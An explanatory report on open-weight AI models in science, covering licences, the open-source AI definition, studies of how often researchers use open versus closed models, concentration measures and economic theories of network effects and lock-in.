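# Open-weight AI models in science and what they show about concentration, lock-in and governance

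## What do open weights, open standards, concentration and lock-in mean?

Most AI models that scientists report using in their papers are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Does that weaken the fear that a few companies will control AI?

A foundation model is one that a developer trains at high cost on broad data and that other people reuse or adapt for many tasks. Language models such as GPT and Claude are the best known, but foundation models also sort images, transcribe speech and predict the structure of proteins. The initial training takes so much data, computing power and expertise that most users rely on a model somebody else has made. The fear is that if only a handful of firms can make good models, those firms can set prices and terms for everybody else. Science looks like an exception. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues,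 2025) found that 78% of the models used, rather than merely mentioned, in papers since 2019 were open-weight. The share is lower for language models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44.0% of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one.

### Weights, APIs and degrees of release

A model has an architecture, which sets the sequence of calculations, and weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine what the model does with a given input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. After that the weights stay fixed, and the developer can copy them like any other data. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about a trillion weights.

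The developer of a closed model withholds the weights and usually offers access through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Requests go over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back only the answer. With an open-weight model, customers can download the weights and run the model themselves.

Large 4 went through both stages within a month. Mistral opened a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 29 October. In between, it trained the model further. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that, by the company's figures, the score on a test of coding agents rose from 28% to 41%. The API price for a million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one) fell from $1.36 to $0.70. Customers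 had reason to welcome both changes, but Mistral controlled them and could as easily have made worse ones. Someone who has downloaded the weights keeps that version for good, but doesn't receive later improvements automatically. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) points out that Mistral intends to strengthen the model's safeguards against use in hacking, and that people who run their own copy will get the improvement only if they install a newer version.

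API access and downloadable weights are two points on a longer scale. Of the 1,629 foundation models that Trišović and colleagues catalogued, 48% had open weights and 8.6% had restricted access, while 26% never left their developers. For the remaining 18% they found no documentation that settled the matter. Among models that do come out, the main degrees are these:

| Degree of release | What an outsider gets | Examples |
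|---|---|---|
| API access only | Answers to requests | Claude, most GPT models |
| Weights under a custom licence | The files, with conditions on their use | Mistral Large 4, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Meta's Llama 4 |
| Weights under a permissive licence | The files, free to use, change and sell | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Open-source AI | The files, the training code and full information about the data | EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo |

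The two middle rows differ only in the licence, the contract that governs what people may do with the files. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) sorts the conditions that custom licences add. Some set a revenue limit. For example, a company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Others require branding, such as the words "Built with Llama", or forbid certain uses. Courts have tested few of these terms. Lambert, who helped build OLMo and campaigns for open models, considers none of these licences open source.

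### What open-source AI requires

"Open source" has had a settled meaning for software since 1998, when the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, began to maintain a definition of it. The organisation's Open Source AI Definition extends the idea to AI models. Under this definition, an AI system is open source only if everyone is free to use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. These freedoms are of little use without the system's components, so the developer must also publish the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

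Data information is the disputed part, because it can fall short of the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes data by what the law allows. A developer must share data that it may lawfully pass on, say where to find data that is public or for sale, and describe in detail data that it cannot share, such as medical records. Critics reply that without all the data nobody can fully reproduce or audit a model. The organisation answers that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the few fields where all data is open, and would exclude medicine. Both sides have a point, because a hospital could use a good description to assemble a matching dataset from its own patients but could not check the original records for errors.

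Mistral Large 4 meets only part of this definition. Its licence lets people modify the model, train it further and pass it on, as long as they include the licence notice. But a company that offers "model as a service", meaning it gives outsiders access to a model and lets them largely control its inputs or settings, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. This restriction conflicts with the freedom to use the system without asking permission. The model also falls short on data. KIberblick notes that at release Mistral stressed that it had trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, and left a detailed technical report for later. Outsiders cannot work out from these details what text the model learned from.

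A permissive licence does not make a model fully open either. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases its models under the permissive MIT licence, but Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) examined the family in January 2025 and judged it "at best" open weights, because the company had withheld its training data and crucial parts of the training process. Prominent models are usually released this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen of them and found that none supplied the data recipe. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open source, so a higher count would have suited its interests. Some models do disclose their data, including Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, both near the top of the European Open Source AI Index.

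When only the weights are released, users depend on the developer most once the model becomes outdated. They can run and adapt the model indefinitely, but they cannot build its successor in the same way, so they wait for the developer's next release.

### Network effects, switching costs, lock-in and concentration

Economists use several terms to describe how a few suppliers come to dominate a market. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or compatible products. A messaging app, for example, is useless to its only user but becomes more valuable with each friend who joins. A switching cost is what a user must spend or give up to change suppliers. A family that changes banks has to redirect its wages, rent and subscriptions, even if the new bank offers better rates.

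Lock-in is a state in which users stay with a product because the burden of switching outweighs the benefit of a better alternative. For example, suppose a printer accepts only its maker's cartridges. A rival's ink would save the owner $60 over the printer's remaining life, but using it would require a new $100 printer, so the owner stays. The maker could even charge up to $40 more for ink over that period before switching would save the owner money.

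Concentration is the degree to which a few suppliers account for most of a market or most use. A town where three supermarkets sell all the groceries is concentrated in this sense. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms in the market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If the three supermarkets have shares of 50, 30 and 20%, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest supermarket contributes about two-thirds of the index with half the sales. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the measure approaches zero when many firms of similar size share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

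American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. A market split equally among five firms scores 2,000, and one split equally among six scores 1,667. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies may rebut the presumption. If the two smaller supermarkets merged, the index would rise by 1,200, to 5,000. The threshold is a judgement, and it has changed over time. The 1,800 figure dates from 1982, and the agencies raised it in 2010 and restored it in 2023. According to Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*, both agencies kept the 2023 text after the presidency changed hands.

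An HHI also depends on what one counts. For AI models, it could be based on shares of revenue, requests or scientific papers, and a supplier that leads on one measure may trail on another. A high HHI does not prove lock-in, since shoppers in the town can try a different supermarket next week. Lock-in can also occur in a market with a low HHI. For example, a dozen makers of coffee machines could split a market evenly and still lock in their customers because each machine takes only its maker's capsules.

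### Why a model is not a standard

People who hope that open weights will keep AI competitive often confuse them with open standards. An open standard is a published specification of how parts fit together, which any firm may implement on terms no single firm controls. The shape of a wall socket is a standard, and it lets a household replace one maker's kettle with another's. Weights are a product, like the kettle, and letting people copy them for free does not create a standard.

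Firms that implement a standard can build different products and compete over whose is best, whereas firms that host Large 4 all offer the same model, so they compete on price, speed and service. A customer can switch between these hosts and still get the same answers. Replacing Large 4 with Qwen changes the answers, so the customer has to check whether the new model still does the job.

Some things in AI can nevertheless act as standards, and interfaces are the clearest case. Many suppliers accept requests in the form that OpenAI devised for its own API, so a program can move from one of them to another with small changes. The form of the reply matters too. Large 4 can return its answers in a fixed layout of JSON, a published text format that almost any software can read, which makes the model easier to replace.

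File formats play a similar role for the weights. Software that can read a format can load any model saved in it, if it also supports the model's architecture. But a format can also tie a model to a supplier. Mistral, for example, published Large 4 both in full and in a compressed version that uses NVFP4, a number format suited to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

A widely shared base model can have effects like those of a standard. A base model is one that other developers take as the starting point for their own, and when enough of them choose the same one, tools and know-how develop around it. The European Open Source AI Index lists more than fifteen systems that organisations other than Meta, including Stanford University and Nvidia, built from a version of Meta's Llama. Work done for one Llama derivative often carries over to another. However, Llama lacks the shared control of an open standard,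 because Meta alone decides what the next version contains and on what terms people may use it. Influence can also become concentrated among a few models even when they are free. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Hugging Face data in which about 200 models, 0.01% of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads. It warns that the decisions made by these models' developers become the default for everyone who builds on them.

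### The layers of the AI market

AI reaches its users through several layers. Chips do the calculations. Cloud companies own the data centres that hold the chips and rent out computing time. Developers train models on that hardware, interfaces connect the models to other software, and people use the models through applications such as chatbots and coding assistants. Each layer has its own suppliers, so a market can be open at one layer and concentrated at another.

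Openness can differ widely between layers. Large 4 is open to makers of applications, but Mistral keeps a say over who sells access to it, and Nvidia supplies the chips. Anyone may download the model, but the standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and even the compressed one needs four high-end Nvidia chips, so most organisations would have to rent the hardware or pay a host. Mistral's licence requires a separate agreement for hosting. A firm that builds the model into its own accounting software owes Mistral nothing as long as its customers cannot use the model freely.

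The HHI for the same market can therefore be low or high depending on whether it measures hosts or developers. If a single open-weight model displaced all others and ten hosting companies of equal size served it, the index would be 10 × 10² = 1,000 among hosts, well under the American threshold, but 10,000 among developers. A customer could change hosts in an afternoon but would still be using the same developer's model.

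## How much of the AI used in science is open-weight?

The open-weight share depends on which models one counts. Trišović and colleagues, who followed published papers up to 2024, put it at 78% for foundation models of every kind. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* puts it at 44.0% in the first half of 2026 for papers that rely on a single family of language models.

### Counting every kind of foundation model

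Trišović and colleagues at MIT started from a list of 2,100 AI models kept by the research group Epoch AI. They selected the 1,629 that met their definition of a foundation model, which includes old image classifiers as well as the models behind chatbots. Students helped them determine whether outsiders could download each model, use it only through an API, or not get it at all. They then searched Semantic Scholar, a free database of more than 200 million papers, for papers that cite these models. They obtained the text of 522,248 such papers, which contained 1,432,152 in-text citations.

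A citation alone is weak evidence that a paper used a model, because authors often cite models only as background. In 2024, 2.5% of all publications cited models only in this way, more than the share that used or customised one. The team therefore had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, classify each citation from the three sentences around it as a mention, use without changing the model's weights, or customisation, which means further training. Use and customisation together make up adoption. One passage was enough to classify a whole paper, so a paper with nine mentions and one case of further training counted as customisation.

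Under that rule, a paper is more likely to be wrongly counted as adopting a model the more often it mentions one. In a hand-labelled sample, GPT-4.1-mini mistook a mere mention for use 2.8% of the time and for customisation 1.8% of the time, so each mere mention had a 4.6% chance of being counted as adoption. If the errors were independent, a paper with ten mentions and no real use would have a chance of 1 − 0.954¹⁰, or about 38%, of being misclassified. To correct for this, the team hand-labelled papers with between one and thirteen citing sentences, estimated the error rate for each number of sentences and lowered its totals accordingly. Customisation needs the correction most because it is rare. The team calculated that a 5% error rate would turn a true share of 0.3% of publications into 0.48%.

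The researchers also had to account for papers behind paywalls, which they could not read, so they gave more weight to the papers they could. If 300 papers cited a model in a given year and the team could read 100 of them, each of the 100 counted three times. This works as long as authors who publish behind paywalls use models in much the same way as authors who don't.

After these adjustments, about 1.5% of all 2024 publications had adopted a foundation model. About 1.1% used one as it was and 0.3% customised one (the parts don't add up to 1.5% because of rounding). Adoption varied widely between fields, from 38% in linguistics and 19% in computer science to 1.0% in medicine and 0.5% in physics.

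Vision models, which analyse images, made up 62% of adoptions and language models 25%. In nearly every field, the average adopted model was three to six years old. ResNet-152, an image classifier, was the most adopted model in engineering, mathematics, medicine, physics and several other fields. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shape of proteins, accounted for 41% of adoptions in biology and 56% in chemistry.

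These favourites help to explain why the open share is so high. A medical team that wants to find tumours in scans can take a classifier trained on everyday photographs and train it further on its own images, which is simplest if the team has the weights. Scientists customised 40% of the open-weight models they adopted, compared with 18% of the closed ones. Hardware is seldom an obstacle. The average model adopted in medicine had 73 million weights, few enough to run on a desktop computer and less than a ten-thousandth of the number in Mistral Large 4.

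The open share ranged from 67% in physics to 89% in chemistry. Among papers published since 2023, after ChatGPT had made closed language models famous, the share held or rose in eleven of the twelve fields listed. The exception was linguistics, where it fell from 86% to 85%.

Closed models used through an API accounted for at most the other 22% of adoptions, and possibly much less. That 22% also covers undocumented models and unreleased ones, which their developers may still have used in their own papers.

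An earlier version of the study, *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, put the open share at 92%, fourteen points higher than the later version. It drew on a longer list of models (1,942) and about half as many papers. The undocumented part of the catalogue has since grown from 13% to 18%, which may account for some of the drop. Both figures are large majorities, but the size of the change makes the estimate too uncertain to quote to the nearest percent. Microsoft paid for part of the research, and OpenAI supplied free credits for its models. Both companies earn money from closed models, so a finding that scientists mostly use open ones does not obviously serve their interests.

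### Fast growth from a small base

However, Trišović and colleagues found that the use of closed models grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open-weight models. Customisation of closed models grew by 181% a year, compared with 19% for open-weight models.

A rise of 423% multiplies the starting number by 5.23. Suppose that scientists use models 100 times in some year, and that 90 of those uses are of open-weight models and 10 of closed ones. At the rates above, the numbers would develop as follows:

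| | Open-weight uses | Closed uses | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 90 to 10 |
| After one year | 90 × 1.24 = 111.6 | 10 × 5.23 = 52.3 | 68 to 32 |
| After two years | 111.6 × 1.24 = 138.4 | 52.3 × 5.23 = 273.5 | 34 to 66 |

The open-weight share of use would therefore fall from 90% to a third within two years, even though the use of open-weight models kept growing. This example illustrates compound growth and is not a forecast. The starting split is invented, and no product keeps multiplying its users by five once most people who want it have it.

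Unlike in the table, the open share barely moved in the record through 2024, probably because closed models started from almost nothing. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early closed language model, only in June 2020. If closed models had made up 0.1% of use that year, three years of growth at these rates would have lifted them to only about 7%. High growth rates are normal for anything new. These rates are evidence that scientists had begun to take up closed models, but not of how far the change would go.

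### Language models since 2023

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, published in August 2026 by Zackary Okun Dunivin of the University of Stuttgart, looks only at language models, the area where closed models are strongest. It covers 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin searched the full text of 21.3 million papers rather than relying on their reference lists, so the count includes models that authors named without citing.

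The search used a dictionary of 159 model names, grouped into 98 families, and found at least one name in 339,787 papers. Many of the researchers had not used the model, and some had not written about AI at all. For example, SOLAR is a language model, but "solar" in most papers refers to energy. Dunivin narrowed the list with three classifiers, programs that sort passages into categories. The first checked whether an ambiguous name referred to the model and was right on 92% of test passages. The second separated use from mention, with 89% accuracy. The third removed disclosures that AI had helped authors with tasks such as polishing their English, and it scored 98%.

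The 92% and 89% accuracy figures measure agreement with labels from a DeepSeek model, which labelled 1,500 passages for each task because hand-labelling enough passages to train a classifier takes a long time. An error that the DeepSeek model made consistently would not show up in these figures. Dunivin did compare the model's labels with 150 hand-labelled passages per task, and they agreed more than 90% of the time.

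Dunivin then split the papers by the number of model families they used: 63,172 (40.1%) used a single family and 94,274 (59.9%) used several. The two groups choose models for different reasons. A team comparing language models wants a broad selection and will include open and closed ones regardless of which it prefers, whereas a team that needs a model to sort court rulings or patient notes usually settles on one. The second team's choice is better evidence of what researchers depend on.

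Among papers that used a single model family, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then, all the open-weight families together had reached 44.0%, about the same as GPT alone. Google's Gemini had 6.2% and Anthropic's Claude 4.0%, which brings the total for the three big closed families to 54.4%.

Researchers used some open-weight models much more than others. Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 22.0% of the single-family papers, half of all the open-weight choices. Meta's Llama fell to 8.6% from a peak of 12.0% in 2025, while DeepSeek had 3.0% and Mistral 0.8%. Chinese developers supplied 60.5% of the open-weight models that researchers chose.

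Open-weight models were far more common in papers that used several families, and 87.2% of those from 2026 included at least one open-weight family. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of them and GPT in 64.6%. Across both groups, 32,388 of the 45,125 papers from 2026, or 72%, used an open-weight family. Advocates of open models could quote 87% or 72% from the same data that sceptics could use to quote 44%, the share among single-family papers. The 44% is the most useful for judging dependence, because it shows what researchers choose when they rely on one supplier. But single-family papers are a shrinking share of the literature, down from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in 2026.

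### The association with Chinese institutions

The choice of model also varies with where researchers work. Dunivin used a regression to compare papers from the same period and research area. The odds that a paper's only model family was open-weight were 2.23 times as high if its first or last author worked at a Chinese institution. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a paper from elsewhere had a 25% chance of using an open-weight model (odds of one to three), a comparable Chinese paper would have a chance of about 43%.

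The preference is for Chinese models and does not extend to other open-weight ones. A second analysis estimated these shares for 2026, after adjustment for research area:

| Authors | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| Chinese name, institution elsewhere | 15.4% | About the same as with no link |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

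Dunivin concludes that researchers are not choosing open models on principle. Researchers at Chinese institutions use other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, slightly less than their colleagues elsewhere, whereas a commitment to openness would lead them to use those models more. The argument is convincing about motives, but open weights may still have contributed to Qwen's success, since being free to download may be a large part of what made Qwen cheap and easy to adopt. Dunivin acknowledges that the data cannot separate the effects of price, performance, language and access. We also cannot observe how widely Qwen would have been adopted if its weights had been closed.

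The rise in the open-weight share extends beyond China. In the papers that Dunivin could analyse by country, the share rose by 23.1 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. Papers with no observed link to China contributed 9.2 of those points, papers from Chinese institutions 10.2, and papers by authors with Chinese names elsewhere 3.7. But China still accounts for a considerable part of total adoption. Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson (2026) found in *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* that China and the United States together accounted for about 53% of the adoptions of foundation models over five years, and that China was well ahead in 2024.

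The analysis by country gives a lower open-weight share for 2026 than the full count, 35.8% instead of 44.0%. It includes only the 48,129 of 63,172 single-family papers for which OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, recorded the country of the first or last author. Papers that used an open-weight family were more likely to be left out. Over the whole period, Dunivin found a country for 65.9% of them, compared with 82.1% of the papers that used a closed family.

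If 44 of 100 papers used open-weight models and 56 used closed ones, those rates of coverage would leave 29 of the open-weight papers and 46 of the closed ones. The open-weight share would drop to 39% without any change in the models used. The records for 2026 are even less complete, with a country listed for only 39.5% of the papers that used Qwen that year, which helps to explain the remaining gap. The 44.0% is therefore the better estimate of how common open-weight models are. The smaller sample probably also understates their growth, because coverage was higher in 2023, when the catalogue listed a country for around nine in ten papers whose authors' names Dunivin could classify.

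### Why the two counts differ

The studies measure different things over different years:

| | Trišović and colleagues | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Papers that cite foundation models of any kind | Papers that name and use generative language models |
| Period | 2019 to 2024 | January to June 2026, from a count that starts in 2023 |
| Unit | One adoption of a model | One paper that uses a single model family |
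| Result | 78% open-weight | 44.0% open-weight |

Vision models can't explain the whole difference, because linguists mainly adopt language models, and by the first count 86% of the models they adopted were open-weight. The three they adopted most were BERT-Large, XLM-RoBERTa and RoBERTa-Large, older open-weight models that researchers use to label or compare texts rather than write them. Dunivin excluded models of this type and counted only generative ones, which produce text and power chatbots. Open-weight models therefore dominate among foundation models as a whole, and did so even among the older language models, but they don't dominate among generative language models when a researcher uses only one family.

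The trends also differ, mostly because the studies cover different periods. Closed models grew faster in one study and lost share in the other. Between 2020 and 2023, closed language models were entering a field where scientists had used almost only open models. From 2023 onwards, open-weight developers were catching up with GPT, which had held almost the whole market.

### What researchers do with the weights

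Why do so many scientists want the weights at all? Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, tried to answer this by reading papers closely. They work at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The three reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight open-weight families, such as GPT-2, Llama 2 or Mistral, in the title or abstract. They kept the 258 whose authors had needed the weights, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This gave them eight kinds of use:

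| Kind of use | What researchers do | Are weights needed? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Broaden a model's knowledge with a large body of new text | Yes | 8% |
| Compression | Shrink a model so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to one that sees images | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how a model runs on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
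| Modification | Change a model's workings in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | Yes | 16% |
| Fine-tuning | Train a model on a smaller set of examples for one task | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Inspect a model's internal calculations | Mostly | 27% |
| Prompting | Send a model requests and study its answers | No | Not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. In one, researchers in Singapore examined Llama 2 and Mistral models, found a few layers that help a model refuse harmful requests, and edited those layers to make the refusals harder to get around. Another team shrank a version of Llama 3 until it ran on a mobile phone. Neither experiment could have been done through an API.

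Researchers did little with closed models except prompt them. Miller and colleagues found no fine-tuning among their papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3, and needed a separate search to find eight papers that had fine-tuned an older GPT model. OpenAI sells fine-tuning through its API, but customers can choose from only a few methods and see only a few summary measures of the result. OpenAI can also change the terms. During the CSET study, it cut the limit on training data uploads from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes, so a team with more data than that would have had to ask for an exception or redesign its project.

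Open weights also let other people check a result. A developer can retire a closed model at any time, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used it. Even while the model is available, its users may not know exactly what they are testing. Miller and colleagues describe a group that measured ChatGPT's mathematical ability through the public website because it had no API access to GPT-4 at the time. The group could not tell which version of the model was answering or control how random its answers were. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, that whether an experiment supports its conclusion often depends on assumptions about the model, and that in many cases researchers can justify these assumptions only with information that is unavailable for closed models.

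Many researchers have good reasons to choose a closed model. The most capable models have usually been closed, they come with convenient interfaces, and users don't have to find and run suitable hardware. A psychologist who wants to sort 10,000 survey answers only needs to write prompts. People who study the use of AI in science often choose closed models too. Trišović and colleagues tried several open models for sorting citations before settling on GPT-4.1-mini, which gave the best results.

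The CSET figures don't show how common these practices are in science as a whole, because CSET selected papers that needed model weights. The 67% figure indicates that such papers mainly fine-tune models, but it doesn't measure the share of scientists who do. Most of the papers also come from computer science, where the model itself is often the object of study.

*An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse in the Scientific Process* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) covers the natural sciences. Its authors searched four large open-access publishers, including PLOS and Frontiers, for terms such as "deep learning" and "model weights". Of the 17,718 papers they found, 6,956 were natural-science papers that met their criteria. An OpenAI model read these and classified 1,833 as reusing a model that someone had already trained. In 1,329 of those, or 72.5%, researchers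 had adapted the model to a new task. (The paper prints 70.29%, which does not match its own counts.) In 318 they had moved a model into different software, and in 50 they had rebuilt one from its published description. Most of the models (61%) were used at the testing stage, where scientists apply them to experimental data.

Synovic and colleagues did not record whether the models were open or closed, but their result is consistent with mostly open-weight use, because adapting a model usually requires its weights. Their 72.5% figure for adaptation is probably too high for natural science in general. Trišović and colleagues found that only 24% of adopters in biology customised a model, because so many run AlphaFold as it is. The search terms may explain part of the gap, since an author who writes about "model weights" or "Hugging Face" is more likely to have retrained a model than one who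 reports a protein structure in passing.

### The use that papers do not record

All of these studies rely on what authors report, and much of scientists' AI use goes unreported. Scientists ask chatbots to explain a method, fix a program, summarise articles or improve a paragraph, and journals do not expect a citation for most of that. Trišović and colleagues note that surveys of scientists find high rates of use for such tasks, whereas their count puts adoption at about 1.5% of publications. Both can be right, because the surveys include every kind of help, while the count includes only models that mattered enough to appear in the paper.

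Where papers disclose this everyday use, the evidence points strongly to closed models. When Dunivin removed statements disclosing help from AI, 11,080 papers dropped out of the count because they contained no other use of a language model. ChatGPT accounted for 72.3% of the removed mentions. In a sample of 150 such statements, 71% concerned preparing the manuscript and 21% concerned other tasks, such as writing code or searching the literature.

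Dunivin's own paper used a DeepSeek model, which has open weights, to label the training passages, and the study's rules count this as scientific use. OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped write the programs and drafted much of the appendices, but the third classifier is meant to remove statements about that kind of help. The count would therefore keep mainly the use of DeepSeek, although a reader who wanted to know which companies the project depended on would need to know about both.

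Including everyday use would almost certainly lower the open-weight share, although nobody has measured by how much. Some use of open-weight models is hidden, though, and counting it would raise the share. Synovic and colleagues searched by keyword because scientists often fail to cite the software they use, and that software can contain an open-weight model. A biologist who counts cells with a microscope's own program may not know that the program contains an image classifier.

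The databases also hold mainly papers in English, which probably leaves out much Chinese research, where Qwen is likely to be strongest. Companies publish only a fraction of their research, so a drug maker that runs an open-weight model on confidential data may never appear in any count. Papers come out months or years after the work they describe, so the counts understate use of the newest models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, released in August 2025, had reached only 0.7% of single-family papers by the first half of 2026, and Dunivin expects that share to grow.

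Finally, a paper is a crude unit of use, since it counts once whether its authors sent a model ten requests or ten million.

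## When do network effects and switching costs lock a market in?

Usage figures show which products people have chosen, but not whether they could still switch. A product may lead because it is the best, because everybody else has it, or because leaving it is too expensive or difficult. In the 1980s, economists developed most of the theory of lock-in, using telephones, typewriters and video recorders as examples. They still disagree about how often a market gets stuck with the wrong product.

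### How expectations can pick the winner

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled rival firms whose products have network effects. These effects can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software or a popular car has more mechanics who can repair it. In each case, buyers have to guess how many other people will buy the product.

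In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay up to b + v(y) for a product, where b is what the product would be worth to that customer if no one else used it, y is the expected number of users of compatible products, and v(y) is the extra value those users bring. Each firm decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales and customers' expectations as given. An outcome is an equilibrium only if those expectations turn out to be right.

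More than one outcome can pass this test. Suppose two firms sell incompatible products that cost nothing to make. Without other users, either product is worth $12 to the customer who values it most, and a dollar less for each additional thousand customers. A network of y thousand users adds 5√y dollars to a product's value for every customer. If people expect the first firm to have 16,000 users and the second to have none, the first firm's network adds 5√16 = $20. To sell q thousand copies, that firm must charge 12 + 20 − q dollars, so its revenue in thousands of dollars is q(32 − q), which is highest when q is 16. It sells 16,000 copies at $16 each, just as people expected. With no network, the second firm couldn't win a customer even by giving its product away.

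If people instead expect each firm to have 9,000 users, each firm's network adds $15 to the value of its product. Each firm can then charge 12 + 15 − 9 − q dollars, and it earns most by selling 9,000 copies at $9. These expectations also come true, even though the products, costs and customers haven't changed. Katz and Shapiro suggest this may explain IBM's rapid rise in personal computers, since buyers expected IBM to lead.

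The first outcome depends on a strong network effect. If the network added only 2√y dollars, a firm that everybody expected to win would sell just 9,000 copies. The next customer would pay almost $3 for a product with no other users, so the second firm could enter and the monopoly would not hold.

### Why a large firm may refuse compatibility

If the two products work together, customers care about the total number of users and no longer mind which firm is bigger. With the original numbers, each firm then sells about 12,250 copies at $12.25:

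| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, first firm expected to win | $256,000 | $0 | 16,000 |
| Incompatible, equal shares expected | $81,000 | $81,000 | 18,000 |
| Compatible | $150,000 | $150,000 | 24,500 |

Customers do best with compatible products, and so do two firms of equal size, but a dominant firm would lose $106,000 by agreeing to compatibility. Katz and Shapiro found more generally that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while small firms tend to favour it.

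Whether competing products become compatible therefore depends on whose consent is needed. The leading firm can veto a joint standard, which needs the consent of every firm that adopts it, but a rival can build an adapter alone. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM's. Strict patent or copyright protection can force a rival to negotiate before building an adapter it could otherwise have built alone.

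A payment between firms can also resolve the deadlock. In the example, the second firm gains $150,000 from compatibility, so it could pay the first firm $120,000 for its consent and both would be better off. But part of what a small firm gains from compatibility is business taken from the leader, so it may build an adapter that costs more than its total benefit to society.

Katz and Shapiro's model covers a single period, so a firm that falls behind cannot recover. Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington (2009) let firms compete over many periods and found that dominance is less likely than the one-period model implies. As long as network effects are not too strong, firms that start with similar numbers of users choose to make their products compatible. If one of them pulls ahead and makes its product incompatible, the smaller firm cuts its prices until the gap narrows and both want compatibility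 again.

### Why users may stay when all would gain by moving

Users can also be stuck with an old product when a better one is already on sale. *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985) shows that the benefits of a shared standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when firms have incomplete information. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". It does not happen if all firms have the same preferences and know everything relevant, including what the others want.

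Suppose two firms share an old standard worth 10 to each. A new one would be worth 14 to each if both adopted it, but using either standard alone is worth only 6. If each firm knows the other's preferences, the first can safely move, because the second will follow to get 14 instead of 6. Now suppose the first firm can't switch back and thinks there is only a 40% chance that the second likes the new standard enough to follow. Moving is then worth 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.2 on average, less than the 10 it already has. The first firm stays, and so does the second, even if the second would have followed.

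These two firms could solve their problem by talking to each other. Talking helps less when there are thousands of users, or when some of them prefer the old standard and have reason to discourage the rest from switching. Users can also move too quickly to a new standard and strand those who can't follow, which economists call excess momentum.

### How early chance can decide the outcome

Neither model explains how a market arrives at one product rather than another. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, proposed that small accidents can decide which product wins. He had set out the model in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

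Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time and choose once. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price or advertise it. Each user's payoff is a private taste plus r times the number of people who have already chosen the same technology:

- payoff from A = a + r × n_A
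- payoff from B = b + r × n_B

For a user who prefers A, a is larger than b. This user still chooses B if b + r × n_B is greater than a + r × n_A, which rearranges to

n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

User numbers affect the choice only through B's lead over A. Suppose the user values A at 10 and B at 8, and r is 0.1. The threshold is (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20, so the user switches to B once it leads by more than 20 adopters. With 50 earlier users of A and 65 of B, A is worth 15 and B 14.5, so the user chooses A, their private preference. If B has 75 earlier users instead, it is worth 15.5 and the user chooses B.

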